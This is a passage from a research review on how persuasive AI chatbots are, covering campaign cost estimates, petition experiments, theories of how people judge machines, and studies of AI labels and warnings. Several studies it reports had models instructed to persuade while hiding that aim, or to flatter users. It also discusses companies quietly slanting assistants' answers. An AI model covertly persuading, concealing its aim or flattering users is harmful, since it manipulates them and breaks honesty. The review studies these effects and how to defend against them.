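Chen and colleagues also estimated what campaigns would pay to persuade voters through conversations with AI. They recruited people for conversations in three ways and assumed that each conversation would have the same lasting effect as in their survey experiment, 5 percentage points, so it would take 20 conversations to persuade one voter.

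| Source of participants | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues estimate that traditional campaigning costs $100 per persuaded voter, based on YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. Campaign professionals told them that 1,000 views cost about $50 during the 2024 election, or 5 cents each. To estimate a video's effect outside a survey, they asked 12 experts how much of the effect measured in the survey would remain. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points. Persuading one voter would therefore take 2,000 views, which cost $100.

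So AI looks cheaper, but the comparison assumes that 1% of the video's effect and 100% of the chatbot's carry over to the real world. If 14% of the video's effect carried over, which is the experts' median estimate, persuading one person would take about 143 views and cost about $7. The chatbot would then cost roughly seven to ten times as much. If only half of the chatbot's effect carried over, its cost would rise to between $96 and $148.

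One reason to discount the video more heavily is that someone waiting for a YouTube video may not be paying attention, while someone answering a chatbot is. The researchers also point out that experts tend to overestimate persuasion and that real campaign effects are often minimal. But they acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because people recruited through Meta engaged with it less than those recruited through Prolific. The $48–$74 range is best read as what AI persuasion might cost under favourable assumptions.

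The estimate also uses chatbots from 2024 and early 2025, which were about as persuasive as campaign videos. If the 1.5-fold advantage of newer models also applied to lasting effects, which is untested, the range would fall to about $32–$49, still well above $7.

Reaching enough people is a separate difficulty. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked with all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would gain an estimated 57,000 votes, and a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million viewers would gain 21,000, which is nearly the same number per person reached. But the YouTube estimate again assumes that 1% of the survey effect survives, and at 14% it would be about 294,000. The Meta estimate is probably too high because a university ran the advertisement, and people respond more readily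 to universities than to other senders.

### Signing a real petition

Sceptics also doubt that changed opinions lead to changed behaviour. Simon and Altay note that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but barely affect how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. Campaigns urging people to stop smoking also do little compared with raising the price of cigarettes. If AI persuasion works the same way, people whose opinions shift ten points on a survey scale might still behave almost exactly as before.

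Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. They randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A leading AI model then tried to persuade the participant to sign, under instructions not to reveal that it was doing so. About a fifth of participants had a neutral chat with an AI instead. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

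In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. The second, in March 2026, used several strategies designed to produce action, and signing rose by 19.7 points. These effects are at least comparable to those the researchers found in earlier trials of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing, although those trials varied widely.

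The conversation appeared to have smaller effects on actions that took more effort or money than signing a petition. In the first experiment, it led participants to give the petition's sponsor about 8p more from their bonus. Participants could also raise money for the sponsor by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and the conversation added 2.3 clicks. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. Because these outcomes are measured in different units, they do not prove that AI has less influence on actions that take more effort or money, but they are a reason not to expect a 20-point effect on voting.

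The experiments refute the idea that AI can change only what people say, but they don't show that changed opinions lead to actions. Effects on opinion and on signing were almost uncorrelated in the first experiment and weakly correlated (0.18) across the eight strategies in the second. The second result adds little on its own. Eight strategies are too few to rule out even a strong relationship, and their effects on signing differed by only 7.5 percentage points.

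In the first experiment, telling the AI to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other persuasive instructions. But the two approaches had almost the same effect on signing (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, supplying facts increased signing by 16.2 points, less than any other strategy. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7. In both experiments, the conditions in which people reported learning most also changed opinion most, but learning had no detectable relationship with signing.

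The difficulty of predicting votes from attitude studies supports the sceptics. Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions, and the fact-heavy technique that changes opinions most seems to be a mediocre way to get people to act. A chatbot that moves opinion by 15 points might bring out no more voters than one that moves it by 5.

It also weakens the sceptics' calculation, which assumes that only some of the people whose opinions change will go on to act. Most of the rise in signing came from existing supporters, who did not need to change their minds, and they signed within minutes, before the effect could fade. If the 5,000 people who talked with the hypothetical campaign's chatbot had been asked to sign a petition, an effect of 19.7 percentage points would have produced about 985 extra signatures, compared with 100 extra votes. The numbers are not equivalent, because voting takes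 more effort than signing. But a chatbot could be more useful for getting a campaign's sympathizers to act than attitude studies suggest, and sympathizers are probably also more willing to start a conversation with it.

On either reading, AI messages still have to reach an audience. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that exposure or engagement may limit AI's influence on behaviour more than the choice of technique does.

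### When people start the conversation

The main reply to the sceptics is that many people now talk with chatbots every day without a campaign inviting them to. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to look for political information. Far fewer people used chatbots then than now.

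In the worked example, only 0.5% of the electorate talked with the campaign's chatbot. If 13% did, there would be 130,000 conversations per million people in the electorate and, if nothing else changed, 2,600 extra votes, which could decide a close election. But this estimate holds only if every chatbot argues for the same side and as hard as one built for a campaign. Someone who asks an ordinary assistant to explain a tax proposal usually gets something closer to a summary.

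Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, studied conversations closer to this kind. They had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six popular models and encouraged them to treat the model as a discussion partner, but did not tell the models to persuade. About 44% of those who discussed policy said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views, and answers to questions about American politics moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

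The American figure happens to be the same proportion of the scale as the 9.4-point average in the British study, but the two measure different things. The British figure is the net shift towards the AI's position relative to a control group, while the American figure is the average movement in any direction, with no control group's movement subtracted. If half the participants had moved up a point and half down a point, the average movement would be one point, but average opinion would be unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues did find shifts relative to people who had chatted about travel, but describe them as modest compared with those in studies where models were told to persuade.

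It is somewhat reassuring that, on average, opinions shifted in similar ways to those in earlier Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. This suggests that ordinary chatbots influence people partly by informing them. However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the Deliberative Polls but not after the chatbot conversations. The six models also had very similar effects. If they shared a slant, it would largely remain even if people used different companies' chatbots.

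These participants were still paid, and the researchers chose their topics. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) used questions that people had asked on Reddit, including requests for advice about mental health. The study found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot replies, compared with 63% of popular human replies to the same questions. But its list of techniques includes logical argument and encouragement, so almost any helpful answer would qualify. An AI also played the user, so the study has no evidence about whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

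People's daily use of assistants weakens the exposure argument much more for the companies that run them than for campaigns. A party still has to persuade people to open its chatbot, while a company that wanted to favour one side could change the answers its users already receive. Simon and Altay expect people to abandon assistants they see as biased, much as conspiracy theorists distrust Wikipedia. But users would first have to notice the bias, which would be hard if it were only a slight slant in thousands of otherwise useful answers.

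Even then, a chatbot's effect on an election would be smaller than its effect on each user, because it replaces other influences. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that estimates of AI's overall influence need to account for what people would otherwise have seen. Someone who asks a chatbot about rent control might otherwise have read a newspaper column or asked a relative, and either could have changed their mind too.

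## Two accounts of how people judge a machine's motives

So far, the dispute over AI's influence has been about how much information a chatbot supplies and how many people will listen to it, but people also respond to what they think an adviser wants. If a friend tells a driver that she needs new brakes, she will probably book the repair. If a garage that is short of work tells her the same thing, she might get a second opinion elsewhere. It is less clear how she would respond if the car's own software told her, because that depends on whether she thinks software can want anything.

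Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University argued in the 1990s that people respond to computers much as they do to other people. This implies that courtesy, kindness and threats from a machine should affect people much as they would coming from a person. Other researchers, mostly those who study consumers, argue that people see machines as tools without motives of their own. If so, people will drop some of the defences they use against human persuaders, but they will also have less reason to be moved by a machine's kindness.

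### Machines as social partners

Nass's theory, known as "computers are social actors", holds that when a machine gives social signals, such as using language or praising someone, people automatically apply the rules they follow with one another, even if they don't think the machine is human. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) wrote that people can act as if computers deserved human treatment while knowing that they don't. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) distinguished this theory, in which people respond to the computer itself, from a rival in which they are really responding to an unseen programmer.

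*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the proposed explanation, which is evolutionary. For almost all of human history, anything that talked or gave praise was a person, so the brain could safely treat such signals as human, and it has not had time to change in a few decades. Byron Reeves and Nass therefore expected everyone to respond this way, whatever their age or experience.

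The theory's founding experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students facts about American life, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the teaching on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. People show each other the same politeness, because it is awkward to criticize a teacher who asks, "How did I do?" However, each group had only ten students.

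A later experiment measured something closer to compliance. Nass, Fogg and Moon had 56 students rank items by their usefulness for desert survival, discuss each item with a computer, and rank them again. The computer derived its ranking from the student's own by a fixed rule, so it disagreed equally with everyone, and all students saw identical text. The researchers told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. Those students moved their rankings closer to the computer's and found its information better and friendlier. Putting student and computer on a "blue team" had no detectable effect.

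Part of this may have a simpler explanation, since a student who will share a mark with the computer has a practical reason to agree with it, whether or not she feels any team spirit. That reason would not explain why she found the same sentences friendlier, but this difference was the weakest of the study's positive results.

Other experiments extended the theory beyond teamwork. Nass and Moon reviewed evidence that people return favours to computers. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) tested the idea that people prefer partners who resemble them, which would mean that dominant people prefer a dominant computer. *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* describes how they gave 48 people a computer with a dominant or a submissive manner, and concluded that people responded to it as they would to a person with that manner.

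### A failed replication

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants, following the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 on both computers. With a sample this size, a true difference of more than about a third of a standard deviation is unlikely, but the original difference was well over one. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone responds socially to computers regardless of experience.

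Heyselaar suggests that the effect occurs only while a technology is new. In the early 1990s, few people had seen a computer do anything sociable. If so, social responses to chatbots should fade too, and Heyselaar cites a study in which people who talked with a chatbot for three weeks found it less likeable each time. Participants in 2022 may instead have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite on both. Both groups' ratings were close to those of the polite group in 1994, as would be expected if they had, but ratings by different students three decades apart are not really comparable.

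The failed replication is weaker evidence about chatbots than about the computers of the 1990s. The program in the experiment deliberately avoided the word "I" and any mention of feelings, whereas a companion app uses both constantly. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) gives this difference as a reason to expect the theory to hold for language models. People may still respond less socially to machines than to humans. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people made more effort to impress an interviewer labelled as human than one labelled as a computer.

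### Machines as tools

The second account begins with the claim that people do not perceive goals, free will or intentions in artificial agents. Kim and Duhachek (2018), who make this claim in *The Impact of Artificial Agents on Persuasion*, reason that listeners think about why a person is giving them advice, but think about how a machine works when the advice comes from one.

From this they predicted that messages about the steps of an action would suit a machine better than messages about its purpose. Psychologists call thinking about steps concrete and thinking about purpose abstract. Kim and Duhachek (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, tested the prediction in several studies with 1,668 people in total. In one of them, which Boston University's *Artificial intelligence and persuasion* describes, participants saw a website about preventing skin cancer that featured either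 a human doctor or IBM's Watson, an AI system. The concrete version told them how to use sunscreen, for example by applying it 30 minutes before going out, and the other version was more abstract. Across the studies, people found messages from artificial agents more appropriate, and were more likely to comply with them, when the messages explained how to do something rather than why.

The effect depended on whether the machine could learn from its surroundings by itself, because people do not expect a tool to do that. Today's chatbots seem much less like tools than Watson did, so the effect may be weaker for them. The petition experiments described earlier loosely fit Kim and Duhachek's idea, since helping people plan when and how to act produced more signatures than giving them facts. But the experiments did not include a human persuader using the same strategies, and help with planning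 may be persuasive no matter who offers it.

### Why people argue less with a machine

People may see little point in arguing with a machine if they think it has no real opinions. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments conducted with S. Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told participants either that their partner was an AI chatbot or that it was another participant. In both conditions, a language model wrote the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial view.

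People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino thinks people argue less with an AI because they enjoy changing someone's mind and don't expect to change an AI's. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable, and many said that it could not truly hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded. Arguing makes people think of reasons for their own view, which strengthens it, so people who don't argue are easier to persuade.

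The researchers tested this explanation by changing the conditions it depends on. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The AI lost its advantage when participants read a message they could not answer. The explanation is therefore fairly convincing for topics like exercise. It may not hold for beliefs people care about more, since PsyPost reports that conversations about conspiracy theories worked equally well whether or not people knew their partner was an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels had no effect on one-way policy messages, as Tomaino would expect.

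This effect could also have contributed to the AI's victory over champion debaters in the contest described earlier. The AI's long, instant replies were a strong clue that it was a machine. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies, it probably seemed more human, and participants may have argued back more. That would be a second reason it lost its lead, though nobody has tested this explanation.

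Being impossible to persuade is different from having no ulterior motive. A study by Tormala and Lu, which Stanford University (2025) describes, addresses motives more directly. It found that people were more receptive to opposing views when they thought an AI had written them, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

People can also dismiss what something tells them on the grounds that it is only a machine. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan experiment in which 482 American adults chose what to do in a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. An AI that agreed with their reasoning made them more confident, but one that challenged it did not significantly reduce their confidence. They also saw the disagreeing AI as more machine-like and worse at understanding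 emotions. The experiment apparently had no group that heard the same challenge from a supposed human, so people might have dismissed a person too. Still, participants may have seen the AI as a machine because they had rejected its argument, and not the other way round.

### Checking that companies keep to the rules

The most direct measures of suspicion of a machine's motives come from studies of "moral compliance", which means upholding moral rules that someone else has set. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* that people generally dislike machines making moral decisions. Their five experiments tested whether people would accept a machine that only enforced the rules.

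In the first experiment, 259 people read about a shoe company that had the ethics of its manufacturing checked. Half read that an AI called Evalu8 did the checking, and the rest read that an executive did. Intentions to buy the shoes averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. In a second experiment, with 396 Australian students, the gaps were 0.4 to 0.5 points for T-shirts and milk. In the third, which was about a bank, 299 people rated the checker's ulterior motives at 3.02 for the AI and 4.36 for the executive. This difference statistically accounted for part of why people viewed the bank more favourably when it used the AI.

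The comparison put the human executives at a disadvantage because the scenarios mentioned that executives' pay depended on profits, so an executive would gain personally by overlooking a bad supplier. People might have trusted an outside inspector on a fixed salary as much as they trusted the AI.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers told some of their 601 participants that the checker had previously put money before ethics. The gap in buying intentions was about 0.3 points with or without this bad record, although the researchers had expected the record to remove the AI's advantage by making both checkers look equally bad. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a deep-seated belief that humans are more self-interested, since participants still rated the human's motives as worse.

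| Checker | Ulterior motives, no bad record (1–7) | Ulterior motives, bad record (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.89 | 4.84 |
| Executive | 3.64 | 5.34 |

The AI's rating rose by almost two points, to well above that of an executive with no bad record. This suggests that people start out assuming machines have no ulterior motives, and that a single piece of bad news can overturn that assumption. Participants may have meant that the company had built the AI to favour profits, rather than that the AI itself was greedy.

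In the last experiment, which did not use the word "executive", 302 Americans rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 46.9 for applying existing rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. People were more willing to accept AI as an enforcer, but even then did not clearly prefer it to a human. When asked to explain their answers, 35% of those in the enforcement group mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the other group.

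All these participants judged a company from the outside, and the AI gave them no instructions. People who like the idea of an AI policing a shoe company's suppliers may feel differently when it polices their own expenses.

### What each account predicts

None of these experiments included a threat, and few included anything like an order. The predictions below are extrapolated from the two accounts, and the ones about threats are the most speculative.

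| Message | If people treat the machine as a social partner | If people see it as a tool without motives |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent claim ("I only want to help you") | Raises trust and compliance about as much as it would from a person | Adds little to the same advice without the claim |
| Order ("File the report by noon") | Works if the machine has a recognized role, but a rude order causes as much anger as a rude boss would | Works if the machine is applying somebody else's rule, and causes less anger |
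| Threat ("File it or I will lock your account") | Causes fear and anger at the machine, and people plead or bargain with it | Works if people think the system can carry it out; they rarely bargain, and blame the operator |

The tool account predicts that benevolent claims will have little effect, because people who think a machine wants nothing can't believe that it wants to do them good. They can still trust its ability or the company that runs it. The prediction about bargaining comes from Tomaino's finding that people think an AI's position is fixed. This gives them little reason to plead with the AI, though they may well complain to the company.

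To test these predictions, researchers need to attribute the same message to both a human and an AI. Suppose that a friendly tone raises compliance by 10 percentage points when people think a human wrote the message. The social account predicts a rise of about 10 points for an AI too, while the tool account predicts a much smaller one. A study that only compares a friendly AI with a cold one cannot distinguish between the accounts, because people who see the AI as a tool might also comply more with a friendly message if they take its tone as a sign of a well-made product.

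### How both could be true

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Nass's social account is mainly about behaviour and the tool account is about beliefs. Nass and colleagues never claimed that people think computers have feelings. A man may thank his phone's assistant out of habit and still assume that it has nothing to gain from recommending a restaurant. If people respond this way, measures of quick reactions, such as politeness or irritation, should support the social account, while questions about motives should support the tool account.

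Which account fits better may also depend on how human the machine seems. Kim's employer, the University of Technology Sydney, reports that giving an AI human-like features or a human name made it better at persuading people with "why" messages. People also became less likely to accept unfair offers from the AI, began to feel judged, and disclosed less. A notice that the source is an AI might not reverse these effects, since *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) points out that the notice leaves the human-like features in place, though it may change how people interpret them.

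This creates a trade-off for companies that want their chatbots to be persuasive. A name and a warm manner may make people friendlier towards a chatbot, but may also make them wonder about its motives, which they would seldom do with a simple tool such as a calculator.

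## Whether it helps to know that the source is an AI or what it wants

If people judge a message partly by what they think its sender wants, telling them more about the sender should change how they respond. An identity label discloses that the sender is an AI, while an intent disclosure also includes what its operator wants it to persuade them of. Lawmakers have mostly chosen identity labels, but experiments from 2026 suggest that these labels barely affect persuasion. Either disclosing intent or giving a general warning that chatbots can have an agenda cuts persuasion by roughly half.

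### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It obliges companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Three other duties cover machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, notices about systems that recognize emotions or categorize people by biometric data, and labels on deepfakes and some AI-written texts about public affairs. (According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026), systems that generate such content had until 2 December to comply.)

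The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how a chatbot should tell users that it is an AI. A plain statement before the first exchange, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word like "assistant" is not. The Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled or become attached, as with financial advice or AI companions. Companies can omit the notice if there is "almost no doubt" that the system is an AI, as with a coding tool available only to professional developers. AI agents must also disclose whom they are acting for.

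The Commission says the chatbot duty should help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and adjust their trust in what it tells them. But a company can meet this duty without disclosing that it has told its chatbot to change people's minds.

### The same chatbot with three different notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both kinds of notice in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. Their 1,500 British participants each chatted with the same GPT-5.6 model about one of 60 policy issues. The model's instructions, the most persuasive from the 2025 British study, told it to argue with facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

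One group saw no notice. Before chatting, a second group saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a sentence explaining that their partner was a chatbot. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and banners repeated the message during the chat. The third group's card also showed the position the chatbot would argue for and its actual instructions, with a note that these included concealing its aim.

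| Notice | Participants | Shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | Knew they had talked to an AI | Openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 | 98% | 7.1% |
| Identity label | 494 | 13.1 | 99% | 7.5% |
| Identity label, intent and instructions | 497 | 6.3 | 99% | 15.5% |

The identity label made no detectable difference to persuasion. Because an experiment can easily miss a real effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Before collecting data, they set the limits at 3.7 points in either direction. After allowing for people's initial attitudes, the estimated difference between the first two groups was 0.06 points, with a plausible range from −2.0 to 2.1. This range lies within the limits, so the two groups count as equivalent. The label might still have reduced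 persuasion by 2 points, about a sixth of the total shift, but probably not by more. It also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

Disclosing the chatbot's intent reduced the attitude shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone. It is less certain that this halved persuasion, because the experiment had no neutral chat for comparison. If attitudes would have risen by 2 points anyway, the chatbot's real effect fell from about 11 points to about 4, a cut of around 60%.

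People who saw the disclosure stayed engaged in the conversation, writing slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. They reported more counterarguing than people who saw only the label, and they were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. They seem to have drawn on persuasion knowledge, which may offset people's usual tendency to argue less with a machine. But the researchers asked about these reactions only after measuring attitudes, so they cannot prove that the reactions caused the smaller shift.

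It is also unclear which part of the card mattered, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the aim, the method and the concealment only together. Many people would distrust a chatbot on learning that it had been instructed to hide its aim, whatever that aim was. A campaign whose chatbot stated its aim openly might lose less of its influence.

### Why an identity label changes so little

The simplest explanation is that people learned nothing new from the label. Almost everyone who saw no label knew that they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of them remembered seeing a label that was not there. The chatbot's long, polished, fact-filled replies probably made it obvious.

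But this cannot be the whole explanation, because labels also fail when people don't already know that the source is an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, the study of policy messages mentioned earlier, 1,601 Americans read a short text that GPT-4o had written in support of a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Without a label, 31% thought an AI had written it, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. With an AI label, nearly everyone believed an AI had written it. Yet the messages moved opinion by 9.7 points overall, and the AI-label and no-label groups differed by only 0.1 points (with a plausible range from −1.7 to 2.0). The label described the author as an "expert" AI model, which may have made it more reassuring than a plain notice. One possible exception is that older people were about 3 points less persuaded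 when the label named an AI expert than when it named a human one.

AI labels affect what people think of a text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. An AI label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for it. This may help explain why earlier research looks so mixed. Several studies reviewed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found that people rate AI-labelled messages as less persuasive or say they prefer human sources, but neither finding is evidence that the messages changed fewer minds.

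Labels seem to have more effect on images than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which warning labels on AI-generated images in social media posts reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. One plausible reason is that an image of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if it is a photograph of a real street. An argument for flood defences can be just as good if a machine wrote it, so readers who learn that one did have less reason to discard it.

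### A warning that chatbots can have an agenda

A general warning about AI may make people more careful even if they don't know a particular chatbot's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In a few sentences, it explained that language models can have motives beyond providing accurate information, that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue.

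In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers combined four attitude questions with a choice of which of two organizations should receive a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each participant's initial view, or took a random side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

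Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with a plausible range from 37% to 60%. The reduction was fairly small, about 2 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with nearly 7 in the British experiment. The warnings may have removed more than half of the real effect. The model usually argued against people's initial views, so regression to the mean would have moved their answers in the same direction and made the persuasion look larger than it was.

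The second experiment also included a specific warning, which added that the researchers had told the model to persuade the participant and showed which position it would argue for. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, which is not a significant difference. But each figure could be off by more than 3 points, and the general warning's effect narrowly missed statistical significance in this experiment, so the evidence for that effect comes mainly from the first experiment and from combining the two. The result suggests that much of the protection comes from realizing that a chatbot may have an agenda at all, though it is too early to conclude that details about its aim are useless.

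The warnings had little effect on people's trust in generative AI as a whole. Trust fell by 0.8 points out of 100 relative to the control group, which was not statistically significant, and a fall of more than 2.4 points is unlikely. So people seem to have become more careful about that conversation without losing trust in AI in general.

A more thorough approach is to teach people how models work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some of the 274 American participants played the part of a language model going through its training, while the others watched a video about the history of AI. Then an AI asked them to donate to charity, tried to get money from them for no stated reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The training lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the untrained people agreed to a request, about 37% of the trained people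 would. The study was small, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. The training takes more effort than reading a few sentences, and there is no good evidence yet that it protects people better.

### Accusations of bias and a foreign name

People are also less persuaded by a model when they are told it is biased against their side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the other party. The strongest version, which also described the possible political affiliations of OpenAI's Sam Altman and showed him with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28%. As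 in the British experiment, people responded by arguing more. Unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, this one also slightly reduced their general trust in AI chatbots.

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced the same GPT-4o model to 403 Americans as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". It moved people about 10 points towards its position on average, and its supposed origin made no detectable difference to how far they moved. The study's equivalence test was less demanding than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's and could rule out only differences larger than 0.28 standard deviations.

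Before the conversation, participants had rated the "Chinese" model lower on benevolence and integrity but not on competence. They were somewhat suspicious of its motives but still accepted its arguments. A likely reason is that the label left them to work out for themselves what a Chinese model might want. One of the two topics was whether social media makes people stupid, and a Chinese company has no obvious reason to mislead Americans about that. Suspicion would make more sense on the other topic, whether national security requires some government surveillance, but only about 200 people discussed each topic, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. By contrast, a warning that the model favours the other party gives people a direct reason to doubt its claims about tax.

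### Why a warning about flattery did less

Warnings seem to work less well when the AI agrees with the user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, such as a time when they had excluded someone. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. Participants saw no banner, a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about the harm this can do to relationships.

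The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But the warnings had no reliable effect on how right people thought they had been or on whether they intended to apologize or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and influence, but the gap may be smaller than it sounds. The warnings reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but all three are nearly the same size. The data are also consistent with a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. The warnings were not very effective, but the study does not prove that they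 had no effect on influence.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Flattery may work through feelings, whereas a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot. Neither warning made people feel less understood or cared for.
- People may think that flattery works on others but not on themselves.
- A warning may give people a false sense that they understand the system, which can make them rely on it more.

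Another possibility is that people had nothing to argue against. The intent disclosure and the warning about partisan bias both made people argue more, which is probably part of how they worked. Someone who hears that she was right to leave her cousin off the guest list has no opposing argument to attack, so to resist she would have to argue against herself. If she thinks she was right, she can also decide that a warning that the chatbot may agree with her "even when you are wrong" does not apply to her.

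The topic is a less likely explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which warning labels failed to stop a flattering AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. If that result holds up, the important difference is whether the AI argues with people or agrees with them, not whether the topic is political or personal.

### Habituation, dishonest operators and lost corrections

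These experiments tested how people respond to a notice in a single conversation. Someone who sees the same warning every day may stop reading it, as many people do with cookie notices. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and cites it as a reason to adapt notices to their context. Even in one short British experiment, about a fifth of the people who saw the intent disclosure did not correctly recall it afterwards.

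An intent disclosure also depends on the operator's honesty. A campaign that tells its chatbot to hide its aim has little reason to disclose it. Disclosure would also put honest campaigns at a disadvantage, since participants who saw it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Incomplete labelling could also do harm. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* cites earlier work showing that when fact-checkers label only some false stories, people become more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. Similarly, people might assume that a chatbot without a disclosure is neutral.

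A general warning avoids much of this problem because someone other than the operator could give it, such as a school, a newspaper or an election authority. Orchinik and Rand's result is therefore more useful than the similar effects of the two warnings might suggest.

The hardest problem is that warnings can weaken accurate messages as well as misleading ones. An automated check rated about 96% of the claims in the British experiment as accurate, so the disclosure mostly made people resist true statements. That wasn't necessarily bad, since a chatbot can mislead people by choosing only the facts that support its side. The harm is clearer in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where ChatGPT was correcting misconceptions. Among people who firmly held a misconception, 34% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the strongest warning. In Fan and colleagues' study, trained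 participants were less likely to give in to the baseless demand for money, but also less likely to donate to charity.

Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that a good warning should make people more discerning, not just more sceptical. Their experiments could not distinguish between the two because they used contested political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. To do so, researchers would need to give the same warning before accurate and misleading conversations and see whether it reduced the persuasive effect of the misleading ones more.

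### When people think they are talking to a human

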